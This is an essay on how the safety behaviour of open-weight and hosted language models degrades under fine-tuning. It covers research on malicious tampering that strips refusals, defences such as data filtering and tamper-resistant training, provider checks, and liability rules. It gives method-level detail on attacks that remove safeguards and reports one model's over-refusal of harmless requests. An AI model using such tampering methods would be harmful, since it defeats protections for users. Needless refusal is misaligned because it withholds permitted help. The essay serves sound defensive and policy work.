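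This weakens the case that developers can stop D, who removes safeguards on purpose and can keep trying until something works. It is less decisive for A and B, who aren't trying to remove safeguards.

### Accidents are easier to limit

One of the hardened Llama models used CRL, a method developed from circuit breaking. After harmless fine-tuning, its average harmfulness was 0.26, about a quarter lower than the ordinary version's 0.35, and the two versions had similar exam scores. After malicious tampering, both averaged 0.85, so testing only against attackers would have shown no benefit from the defence.

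Both figures probably overstate what a typical fine-tuner would see, because they come from the search for the most harmful settings. A and B would normally choose settings that make the model good at its job. But they might choose badly, and 0.26 is too high for B to skip its own test.

Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker form of tampering, with at most 64 training steps and data that was 2% harmful. This falls between a determined attack and a harmless run, much like what would happen if A collected 10,000 dialogues from a forum and failed to notice that 200 were vile. The researchers tuned two defences against this tampering, then searched again for settings that would defeat the tuned versions.

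Booster, a defence designed to make a model learn less from harmful training steps, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after weak tampering from 0.56 to 0.07. On the Llama-3-8B base model, it lowered the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.39 to 0.22. The defences also reduced the models' ability somewhat. With Booster, Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 8 points on the exam, or about 18% of its score, though it had lost 14 with the default settings. Against a full-strength attack, no configuration kept the harmfulness score below 0.82.

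The Qwen result suggests that developers could prevent some accidents by tuning a defence for them. But it covers only one model, and A's run of 1,900 steps would be about thirty times as long as the 64-step run that the defence survived. If Springer and colleagues are right that the damage accelerates as training goes on, success at 64 steps is weak evidence that the defence would survive 1,900.

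Some defences don't survive even harmless training. Unlearning methods, for example, are meant to remove dangerous facts from a finished model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading unlearning methods, because they had hidden the facts rather than erased them.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

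A model can't reveal what it never learned. To see how far this idea goes, O'Brien and colleagues from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, trained several models from scratch. They wanted the models to know ordinary biology but not the parts most relevant to biological weapons. As a stand-in for dangerous material, they used related technical knowledge that is fairly harmless.

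They first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. A simple text search for those terms cleared about 92% of the training documents. To check the rest, the researchers trained a small classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell the unwanted material from ordinary biology.

For the main part of training, they removed every document that the search had flagged, 8.4% of the total. For a shorter final phase, they did the same for one version of the model, but for another they removed only the documents that the classifier rejected, about 5%.

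The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost about $8,100 to rent at the $2.82 per chip-hour used earlier. B couldn't apply filtering to a finished model and would have to train a new one. Even for these fairly small models, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training text, the chips alone would cost roughly $90,000.

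The models' ignorance was hard to measure because always picking the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test scored 46%, when blind guessing should score 25%. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a second format in which the model judged each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

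The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. The computing needed is still only a small obstacle, since each run took 17 hours on two chips and would cost around $100. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle would be getting good training data, because the harmless stand-in dataset and its tests had cost over $200,000. Casper and colleagues, several of whom worked on both studies, are less sure that the need for data would hinder an attacker.

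The result is better still for well-meaning fine-tuners. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, the models' knowledge of the unwanted topics didn't change, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working during the same training. A fine-tuner can't accidentally restore knowledge the model never had, so a developer who filters well gives A and B real protection against the worst consequences of a mistake.

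### What filtering cannot do

The filtered models still did well on questions about the unwanted topics when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. This weakness matters more every year, as more assistants can search the web. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the passage.

Filtering also does little to make a model refuse harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because scientific knowledge depends on precise facts from a small share of the training documents, whereas being rude or helping with a scam doesn't. The ability to write a polite email is enough to write a phishing email. B's assistant could therefore lack any knowledge of biological weapons and still tell a teenager how to hide an eating disorder.

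Filtering may also be harder to apply than one success suggests. Casper and colleagues report that it was ineffective when OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss, its open-weight model. They conclude that results may depend on details that developers seldom publish, such as how much data they removed. Some knowledge also has both harmful and good uses that are hard to separate. For example, a model that can't reason about breaking into a network may not be much use for defending one.

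Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered data more precisely by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. A useful article could then stay in the data without its few unwanted phrases. Their models were too small to do anything dangerous, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents instead had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Training the medical knowledge back into a filtered model took 13 times as many tokens as restoring it after a leading unlearning method.

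B's assistant needs medical knowledge. No developer is likely to remove all of it, but one might remove toxicology, or documents that mention pathogens too often, and B's health assistant would then know too little about overdoses or infections. Even Rathi and Radford's careful method slightly lowered scores in biology, a closely related subject. A developer who filters should therefore tell fine-tuners what is missing. Otherwise, B may learn of the gap only from a customer.

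Developers can also try to make a model's dangerous answers wrong. O'Brien and colleagues added false information to the training data and found no clear benefit over filtering. Sometimes it raised the model's scores on the unwanted topics, perhaps by making it more familiar with the vocabulary. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reports more success with a 14-billion-parameter model designed to give faulty instructions if someone strips out its refusals. After such an attack, 83% of its dangerous answers contained a fatal error, compared with 20% for an undefended model. Further training on harmless text reduced this to 60% after 300 steps and 42% after 3,000, and the figure was still falling. If this behaviour were triggered by accident in a health assistant, its confident false answers could themselves be dangerous.

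### Teaching safety from the beginning

Refusals are a habit rather than a set of facts, so a developer might do better to teach them earlier. For *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain why the content was harmful, turned the worst ones into examples of refusals, and mixed both into the main training data. They introduced this material from the start for some models and after 20% or 60% of training for others, and they trained one group only on safe text throughout.

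The researchers then gave every model the usual safety training and fine-tuned it on school maths problems. With ordinary text generation, the models that had started the safety material after about 20% of training were the safest at the end. Average scores on general ability ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2%, and starting earlier seemed, if anything, to raise them slightly. The models trained only on safe text were the least safe before any later training, which fits the idea that a model must learn something about harmful requests to refuse them reliably.

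This approach addresses B's problem more directly than filtering does, because it tests how much of the model's refusal behavior remains after a harmless fine-tuning run. However, the evidence comes from small models and one kind of fine-tuning. Over-refusal may also be a problem. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the method, reported that its model was more helpful with harmless requests that sound harmful. But *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) found that SafeLM, an earlier model with safety built into its main training, refused so many harmless requests that its instruction-following scores fell substantially.

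### What developers do now

Few developers say much about their efforts to make safety survive fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most popular open-weight language model that each of ten organisations released in 2025. Six organisations mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model would do after tampering, and none reported training a model to resist it. Some developers may have done this work without reporting it, but a fine-tuner choosing between models would have had no way to know.

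There are signs of change. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind one of the ten models, has since written a risk framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. In it, Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences and treat tests under deliberate tampering as necessary before releasing the weights of a highly capable model. Practice still lags behind the framework. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in the same month, describes removing sexual content and personal data from a new model's training text, but leaves filtering for individual harms to the future.

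Casper and colleagues think private companies have little incentive to invest in these defences, and that seems right. A developer who spends money on tamper resistance gets a model that may score a few points lower on public benchmarks, while the benefits go to fine-tuners and the people who use their products.

### Duties of result and duties of effort

A law could try to supply the missing incentive through a duty of result or a duty of effort. A duty of result requires an outcome, such as a model that stays safe after fine-tuning. A duty of effort requires only reasonable steps, such as testing the model and applying known defences, so a developer who takes them complies even if something goes wrong later.

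The evidence rules out a general duty to make safeguards survive modification. None of the 21 models in the TamperBench study would have met that standard, so developers could be sure of complying only by keeping the weights private. A government might decide that some models are too dangerous to release, but it should say so openly, because a ban presented as a technical standard would also take away the ordinary models that A, B and C depend on.

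It is more realistic to require only that developers prevent accidental loss of safety. A regulator could specify several harmless datasets and require that a model's rate of harmful answers not rise by more than a set amount after training on them. Some models might already pass, since Llama-3.2-3B hardly changed in the maths experiment that made Qwen3-1.7B much less safe. But nobody knows how to produce that stability reliably, and the best defences reduce harmfulness much more in one model than in another, so any limit chosen today would be close to a guess.

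Developers could be required to run such a test and publish the results, because the test is cheap compared with training the model. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 80 one-hour fine-tuning runs, half with LoRA and half on all the weights, would cost about $230 at the prices used earlier. Putting 440 harmful requests to each finished model and grading the answers would cost about $270 more. Training the base model would take nearly $3 million of computing at the same rate. Larger models would cost more both to test and to train.

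The evidence also supports requiring developers to try to filter their training data, provided the duty covers only a few well-defined bodies of knowledge and only capable models. Tse and colleagues recommend much lighter measures for models well below the frontier, which seems sensible if the same information is already available elsewhere. Under this duty, developers would report what they removed and how, then try to train the knowledge back in and measure how much training that takes. Requiring a fixed result, such as resistance to 10,000 steps of such training, would be premature because one research team has achieved it with a fairly weak model, while OpenAI's filtering failed.

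Such a duty would also make responsibility easier to trace. If a university lab took a filtered model and trained it on virology papers, it would know it had added knowledge the developer had deliberately left out. With an unfiltered model, no one could easily tell how much of the resulting ability came from the lab's training.

Before spending three weeks preparing data for a base model, B could use published results to check which models tend to lose their refusals, and under which training settings. It would still have to test its own assistant.

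## What else can base-model developers do for those who fine-tune?

Base-model developers can also help fine-tuners in ways other than making the weights harder to alter. Williams and colleagues list duties that a law could place on developers, such as testing likely modifications, vetting customers and enforcing licence terms, but concede that many would be impractical for open models. The reason, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), is that the developer can neither see nor influence what people do with the weights after downloading them. Developers of open models therefore have to do most of their safety work before release.

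### Testing the worst case before release

Testing how often an open-weight model refuses is a poor way to learn what people could do with it, because anyone can train the refusals away. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to the level OpenAI calls High, at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

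For the test described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made a version of the model that almost never refused, then trained it to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

The altered models stayed below High. On average they did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had also placed below High. On most biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as they did. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to biological risk, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead with it.

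OpenAI was judging a model that it wanted to release, although the altered model also came out about level with o3 in tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple, so a real attacker might do better. They also point out that if developers compare each new model with those already available, a series of slightly more capable releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a big step.

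This kind of test is most useful to C, the university lab, which can't afford to test for dangerous capabilities. If OpenAI's specialists couldn't get a model past the High threshold, a student who trains it on a few thousand virology papers probably won't either, unless the papers cover something OpenAI's data didn't. The result becomes less reliable as training methods and tools improve, so C would need to check when the test was done.

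B learns less from a worst-case test, because it doesn't measure how many refusals survive ordinary training on health data. The developer could measure that separately with the harmless trial runs described earlier, for about $500 on a small model. But it can't test every variant, and Tse and colleagues say developers have to consider a whole range of them, including models that people have merged or compressed.

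### Leaving a margin for later changes

Base-model developers can leave a safety margin for the capabilities that fine-tuning might add, much as engineers design a bridge to carry more than the heaviest load they expect. Suppose a developer considers a model too dangerous to release if the model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability, and trials suggest that fine-tuning adds at most 8 points. The developer would then release only models that score below 52, or perhaps below 50 in case fine-tuning can add more than the trials showed.

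This works with open weights, because the developer applies the margin before release. Williams and colleagues note that some developers, including Google DeepMind, already build such margins into their assessments. The main drawback is that a margin can delay or block models that nobody would have misused. If the margin is too wide, A, B and C lose useful base models for no gain in safety.

The gpt-oss results suggest a modest margin for hacking ability may sometimes be enough. Extra training barely improved the model's scores on professional-level hacking challenges, and none of the other methods Wallace and colleagues tried added more than four percentage points. But that was one model, and it had already been trained a lot in related skills. The biology scores rose more, partly because the model had stopped refusing. A developer should therefore remove the refusals before measuring ability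 and setting the margin.

No margin can protect the refusals themselves against someone determined to remove them. A margin against accidental loss makes more sense if it comes with instructions. The developer could say, for example, that refusals held up in its trials with LoRA and up to 5,000 harmless examples at a given learning rate. B could stay within those settings, or test more thoroughly if it went beyond them.

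Williams and colleagues also suggest requiring developers to block or run extra checks on any fine-tuning that uses more than, say, 10% of the computing that went into the original model. Developers can do this only where they control the training. The rule would also miss nearly all the accidents discussed here. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation, 10% of the original computing would be enough for about 100,000 runs like A's.

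### Checks in hosted fine-tuning

In hosted fine-tuning, the provider can inspect the customer's data before training and test the model afterwards. It has good reason to do both. A policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, argued that letting customers fine-tune a closed model fundamentally conflicts with the model's built-in safeguards.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks before and after fine-tuning for GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-4o. Microsoft first screens the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds anything above a set severity. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the model and measures how often the answers are harmful. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model. Microsoft then names the categories that caused the failure and doesn't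 charge for the training.

OpenAI tests fine-tuned models in 13 categories, according to its customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*. Each category has its own pass mark. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it was, which B would otherwise not know.

B would still have to do some testing. The categories include instructions for self-harm and eating disorders, but a wrong dose given in a friendly tone would probably pass. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations for their intended use.

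The checks can also block harmless models. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer building a tool to plan data analysis reported that a model had failed, although one trained earlier on the same data with the same settings had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again and that the customer might have to wait a day or two. This is only one complaint, but it shows that a customer who can't see the test questions or change the pass mark can do little except ask and wait.

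Providers could also have an AI agent audit each job for deliberate tampering. At its best, the agent that Egler and colleagues built caught just over half of malicious jobs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. If 20 of a provider's 10,000 jobs were malicious, the agent would catch about 11 of them and wrongly flag about 100 harmless ones, so about nine in ten flagged customers would be innocent. The 1% is a rough figure because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models.

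A simple audit cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the audit caught only 20.3% of malicious jobs. Having another agent review ten of these audits of the same job raised detection to 49.4% with no false alarms. That would cost more than $10 a job, which a provider could easily add to its price. Providers could reasonably use such an audit to decide which jobs a person should look at, but not to ban customers automatically.

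Hosted checks can cover open-weight models too. VentureBeat describes Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab that trains open-weight models on its own machines. A service like that could test every model it trains, whoever made the base model. But anyone whose model failed could rent a chip for a few dollars an hour and train elsewhere, so the checks would catch the mistakes of people like A and B but do little about D.

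Customers of closed models depend heavily on the provider. OpenAI, for example, is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Deprecations* says that organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and that active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will run only until OpenAI retires the base model. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asked whether the money and computing spent on a model would go to waste. They will once OpenAI retires the base model, although B could reuse its training data with another company's model.

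The closure also means fewer fine-tuners will get free checks from OpenAI. A law that made hosts responsible for everything their customers' models do might lead other companies to close their services too. People who still wanted to fine-tune would then have to use open weights, where nobody has to check anything.

### Vetting customers

A provider can ask who its customers are before it lets them alter a model. Williams and colleagues suggest refusing anyone who has previously broken the rules when modifying a model, which would require a central register of offenders. They also suggest closer vetting for riskier types of modification. That seems better than vetting everyone equally closely, because a startup teaching a model to sound cheerful shouldn't need the same scrutiny as a lab working on viruses.

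OpenAI already has something like this for customers who use its models through its service. Its *Safety checks* describes a special access programme for life-science researchers who need a less restricted model. C might qualify, since a university can vouch for its staff. A pseudonymous hobbyist with a legitimate interest in biology would find it harder to qualify.

Initial vetting can't show what a customer does later, so providers also monitor use. OpenAI classifies requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI warns it, and if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access. B can attach a scrambled identifier to each user's requests so that OpenAI can block that user instead of B. These blocks currently apply to suspicious biological or chemical activity, so a toxicology student using B's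 assistant could be blocked by mistake. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier.

This kind of monitoring requires the provider to process conversations that B's users may think are private. Williams and colleagues worry that legal duties would encourage widespread surveillance, particularly if providers had to store chat logs for long periods to prove compliance. Microsoft's fine-tuning checks are less intrusive, because the company doesn't store the training data for them and keeps only the verdict on whether the customer may use the model. A law could require the same limit, but it would be harder to apply to continuous monitoring, because an investigator needs to see what somebody asked.

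Vetting also gives large developers more power over companies that rely on them. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had acquired. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, given its experience with Elon Musk's other companies. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the cut-off date, the longest notice the contract provided for. The case didn't involve fine-tuning, and OpenAI may have been right to distrust SpaceX. But SpaceX also competes with OpenAI, and outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI acted out of caution or rivalry. SpaceX can find another supplier or use its own models, but B might not survive having to switch.

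Vetting hardly works with open weights. A developer can ask for a name and address before each download, but a single approved person can repost the file.

### Licences

A licence at least still applies in law after someone downloads open weights. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers the company's published weights and any modified version, and downloading the weights counts as agreeing to it. Terms like these take little work to write. Williams and colleagues suggest requiring developers to prohibit modifications that would raise risk too much, and to enforce the ban.

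Licences are hard to enforce. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. To sue over one of these, a developer would first have to find its maker, who might be in another country, and could then spend a lot on lawyers to win very little from a hobbyist. D can ignore a licence quite safely, but B will probably try to comply because it has a registered address and customers who read contracts.

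Carelessly worded licence terms could put honest fine-tuners in breach. Williams and colleagues give fine-tuning that would degrade safeguards as one example of a prohibited modification. A's role-play dialogues might well do that, and A would then have broken the licence without knowing it. If the terms also made fine-tuners cover any fines when something goes wrong, a large developer could shift the cost of its own fragile safeguards onto a company of five people.

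A licence would be more useful if the developer used it to prohibit deliberate removal of safeguards and to ask everyone else to test the model before publishing it. The developer could also list the settings under which its own trials went well. These steps wouldn't stop D either, but A would learn that there was something to test for.

### Supplying information, tests and safety data

Base-model developers can share information with fine-tuners, which works as well with open weights as with hosted models and doesn't require monitoring customers. EU law already requires some documentation, but fine-tuners would benefit from more than a general description of the model. They need to know which requests the developer trained the model to refuse, how often it refused them, and what it could do once the refusals were removed. The developer should already have most of this information, so publishing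 it would take someone a few days.

Williams and colleagues also advise developers to provide or recommend tests for modified models. A ready-made script, with the developer's own scores for comparison, would save B most of the day it budgeted for setting up software, or about $800. It would save less of the $1,600 for writing health requests, because the developer knows little about B's users. Across many fine-tuners, those savings would far exceed the cost of writing the script once. A would gain most, because someone who has to run only one command is much more likely to run the test.

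Some companies already offer parts of this. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* points developers to a free service that checks text for unsafe content. Microsoft offers a service in which one copy of GPT-4o attacks a customer's application and another grades the answers from very low to high risk. B could use both with an open-weight model on its own servers, but it would have to either send health conversations to another company or test only with invented ones.

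People who download an open model can leave such tools out, which is a serious problem for stopping D. But B wants the tools to work, so this is a poor reason to withhold them from B.

The objection to publishing the data that taught the model to refuse is stronger, because an attacker could exploit it. Developers could instead write a separate set of examples for repairing fine-tuned models, including harmless requests to limit over-refusal. They should keep the test requests out of that set, or a fine-tuner could train on them and get a perfect score even if its model was still unsafe.

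Developers also learn about faults after release. The maker of a closed model can correct or withdraw it, but the maker of an open one can only publish a new version and a warning. Williams and colleagues recommend clear version numbers and, where possible, direct notice to fine-tuners whose changes seem to have raised risk. If B has recorded which version it started from, it can tell whether a warning applies, fine-tune the corrected model in about an hour, and repeat its safety test for about $900.

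## Where in the supply chain does safety effort achieve most?

B and the developer of its base model can both make the health assistant less likely to harm somebody. A law that puts all the work on one of them gives the other little reason to try, while a law that requires both to do all of it makes them duplicate some of the work. Economists have studied this problem in other kinds of accidents since the 1960s, and much of their reasoning applies to fine-tuning.

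### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that whoever could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider", should pay for it. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that he aimed to minimise the combined cost of accidents, precautions, spreading losses and running the legal system. He favoured strict liability, under which the chosen party pays even if it was careful, so courts don't have to decide how much care was enough.

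Suppose a developer's recommended training script contains a setting that badly damages a model's ability to refuse harmful requests. The developer can correct it for $1,000. If it doesn't, 1,000 fine-tuners might each spend an hour finding and fixing the fault, which would cost $100,000 at $100 an hour. The developer is the cheapest cost avoider, and once it has corrected the script, nobody else needs to do anything. It would also cost courts less to deal with one developer than with 1,000 fine-tuners.

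Shavell (2002) points out in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* that this reasoning fits cases where either party's precaution would remove the whole risk. It can mislead when both parties should take precautions. This is usually true of fine-tuning, because developers can't yet make refusals reliably survive further training, and fine-tuners can't remove dangerous knowledge that the developer left in.

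### When both parties can reduce the harm

In one of Shavell's examples, an accident costs 100, and the injurer and the victim can each take one precaution against it. The table uses Shavell's numbers but replaces the injurer with a developer and the victim with a fine-tuner.

| Developer takes care (cost 3) | Fine-tuner takes care (cost 2) | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Harm plus precautions |
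|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| No | Yes | 12% | 12 | 14 |
| Yes | No | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| Yes | Yes | 6% | 6 | 11 |

The developer's precaution does more good, but the total cost is lowest when both take care. If the law made the developer pay for all the harm, the fine-tuner would skip its precaution to save 2, and the total would be 13. If the fine-tuner had to pay for all the harm, the developer would take no precaution, and the total would be 14.

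One rule that gets both the developer and the fine-tuner to act makes the fine-tuner compensate injured users, but lets it recover the money from the developer if the developer neglected its own duty. The developer then spends 3 to avoid an expected bill of 12. Since the developer has met its duty, the fine-tuner knows it will bear the loss itself, so it spends 2 to reduce that loss from 10 to 6.

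This only works if a court can say what each party should have done. Shavell notes that a court usually can't decide that for one party without knowing what the other could have done, and at what cost. For example, how thoroughly B should test depends on whether the developer has published trial results for the same base model and settings. But some precautions are worth taking whatever the other party does, such as Shavell's example of using bicycle lights at night. The cheap before-and-after test of refusals is close to being such a precaution, because it can reveal a collapse in refusals in any base model.

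Courts also have trouble checking some kinds of care, such as how often a driver looks in the mirror, an example Shavell gives. Similarly, B could prove that it ran a benchmark, but not that anyone read the answers attentively. Strict liability encourages both kinds of care, because the party pays for the harm however careful it was. It also discourages doing too much of something that remains risky even when done carefully. Under a negligence rule, which makes only careless parties pay, a developer that had passed every required check would have no financial reason to release fewer risky models.

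### One developer or a thousand fine-tuners?

The best place to spend money depends heavily on how the harm is distributed among models. Suppose a base model has 1,000 derivatives, and accidental damage to their safeguards causes $1 million of harm a year, 90% of it from the ten most used derivatives. The developer could spend $100,000 once on a defence that cuts the harm from every derivative by 30%. A fine-tuner could instead spend $4,000, roughly the price of B's first test, on testing and a cheap repair that cut the harm from its own model by 60%. All of these figures except the $4,000 are invented.

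| Who spends | Total cost | Harm averted in a year | Averted per dollar | Per dollar if all derivatives were equally harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, once | $100,000 | $300,000 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| All 1,000 fine-tuners | $4,000,000 | $600,000 | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| The ten most used | $40,000 | $540,000 | $13.50 | $0.15 |

The ten popular fine-tuners give better value than the developer if we assume they cause more than 20% of the harm, and worse value if they cause less. A more effective defence wouldn't change the order in the main case, because even a perfect one would avert only $10 of harm per dollar spent, but a cheaper defence could. A shared patch costing $800, like the one described earlier, would avert $25 of harm per dollar even if it cut harm by only 2%.

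Downloads on Hugging Face are concentrated enough to favour focusing on the ten most popular models, although downloads are a poor measure of harm. Nobody can be sure at release which ten will become popular, whereas the developer's defence protects all 1,000 models from the start.

Doing both is still worthwhile. If the developer acts first, $700,000 of harm remains. Tests by the ten then avert $378,000 of it, or $9.45 per dollar spent. Requiring the same test from the other 990 would cost another $3.96 million and avert $42,000, about one cent per dollar. Each of those tests would be worthwhile only if it cost about $42 or less, including the value of the fine-tuner's time. A's evening of testing might cost less than that if A enjoyed it.

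### What only the fine-tuner knows

The best argument for making fine-tuners responsible rests on differences between them that this arithmetic leaves out. Only B knows what is in its training data, what it built the assistant to do and who uses it. The base-model developer doesn't know that some of B's users have eating disorders, or that many of them ask about one particular blood thinner. B can write test requests about both. It can also decide not to launch, restrict the assistant to simpler questions, or switch it off.

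Williams and colleagues similarly say that upstream developers are unlikely to foresee every modification, and that a fine-tuner working in one field may find the risks there easier to foresee. A developer required to guard against every possible use would have to study medicine, law, teaching and interactive fiction, or forbid most modifications. It is also reasonable to expect a company that earns money from a health assistant to know something about health.

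If the developer paid for everything that went wrong, B would have little reason to use accurate medical data instead of cheaper data. Defenders of a purely upstream approach have to explain why the developer should pay for a choice it could neither see nor prevent.

However, like A with its role-play dialogues, B can know its data without knowing how the data will affect the model. B's knowledge is therefore a strong reason to make B test the finished assistant and describe its intended use, but a weaker reason to hold B responsible for a hidden flaw in the base model that no sensible test would have found.

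### When the fine-tuner cannot pay

Damages are a weaker deterrent for someone who can't pay them in full. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), a person with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm treats the potential liability as $30,000. Such a person may take too little care, or take up a risky activity that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

Suppose a year of testing would cost B $25,000 and cut the chance of a $1 million harm from 6% to 2%. Testing is worth its cost, because it prevents $40,000 of expected harm. But if B has only $500,000, testing reduces its expected liability by only $20,000, so strict liability gives it too little reason to test.

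A negligence rule works better here. If B tests, it owes nothing even if the harm occurs, so testing saves it 6% of $500,000, or $30,000, and B chooses to test. With assets of $300,000, B would save only $18,000 and would not test even under the negligence rule. Shavell proves more generally that negligence rules still encourage proper care at levels of wealth where strict liability no longer does. Neither rule has much effect on A, who earns nothing from the model, or on D, whom nobody can find.

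A law could require fine-tuners to carry insurance. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the buyer could never have paid anyway, so few people in that position would buy it by choice. Compulsory insurance improves safety if the insurer can check how careful its customers are, perhaps by asking for test results. If the insurer can't check, customers may take even less care, because they no longer risk their own money. Shavell (2005) adds in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements can shut out people with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. A would probably stop publishing rather than buy a policy.

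Direct regulation avoids some of these problems. A law requiring B to run a certain test before launch can work even if B couldn't pay a large judgment later, but only if the regulator chooses a useful test.

Another remedy is control-based liability, which makes a party with more money liable for harm caused by someone whose actions it can control. Employers, for instance, often have to pay for harm their employees cause. Shavell argues that this reduces risk to the extent that the additional party has assets at stake and can control the injurer.

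In hosted fine-tuning, the provider can screen the data, test the result and refuse to run the model, so there is a good case for giving it some liability. A developer that publishes open weights can't do any of this after release, so it can only be more careful beforehand or not release the model. Making it pay for all the harm that strangers later do with the model would mostly discourage releases, including useful ones. It would be fairer to make it pay only for harm it could have prevented with reasonable work before release.

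Williams and colleagues mention a use of control that is easier to defend. If a law banned large developers from training on certain data, one of them could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on that data. The law could prevent this by holding responsible whoever has economic authority over the project, even if another company does the training. That would cover a corporate group that uses a small firm to avoid the ban, without making Alibaba responsible for a hobbyist it has never heard of.

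### How a weak rule can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a safety rule for fine-tuners could be worse than no rule. The paper models a game between a regulator, a base-model developer and a fine-tuner. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one firm or both, and the firms agree how to share the revenue from the finished product. The developer then builds a model with some level of safety, which the fine-tuner can raise. If either firm pulls out, neither earns anything.

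In the simplest version, revenue rises in step with the safety of the finished product. Let s<sub>0</sub> be the developer's safety level and s<sub>1</sub> the final one. If the firms split the revenue equally and have the same costs, their profits are

Developer: s<sub>1</sub>/2 − s<sub>0</sub><sup>2</sup>

Fine-tuner: s<sub>1</sub>/2 − (s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>0</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, because going further would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The level reaches 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875.

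If the regulator requires a safety level of 0.4 from the fine-tuner and nothing from the developer, the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. When the developer spends nothing on safety, the fine-tuner has to reach 0.4 alone, and it will, because it then earns 0.04 rather than nothing. The developer therefore stops spending, since it earns 0.2 that way instead of 0.1875.

With these numbers, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.5 can't lower safety. A minimum of 0.6 would raise safety, but the developer would contribute only about 0.05 and the fine-tuner would make no profit. The developer would benefit because the rule would force the fine-tuner to do the work.

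Laufer and colleagues prove that, however the firms split revenue, as long as both get a share, some minimum safety standard just below the unregulated level reduces safety. The drop can be very small. In their worked example, where the firms bargain over the split, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. They also solved 49,686 games in which firms could invest in performance as well as safety, and found that minimum standards could reduce safety there too.

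Regulating both firms can make everyone better off. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25. The firms couldn't rely on a private promise to reach these levels, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the fine-tuner would earn most by raising safety by only 0.25. Under the rule, each firm can count on the other to do its part.

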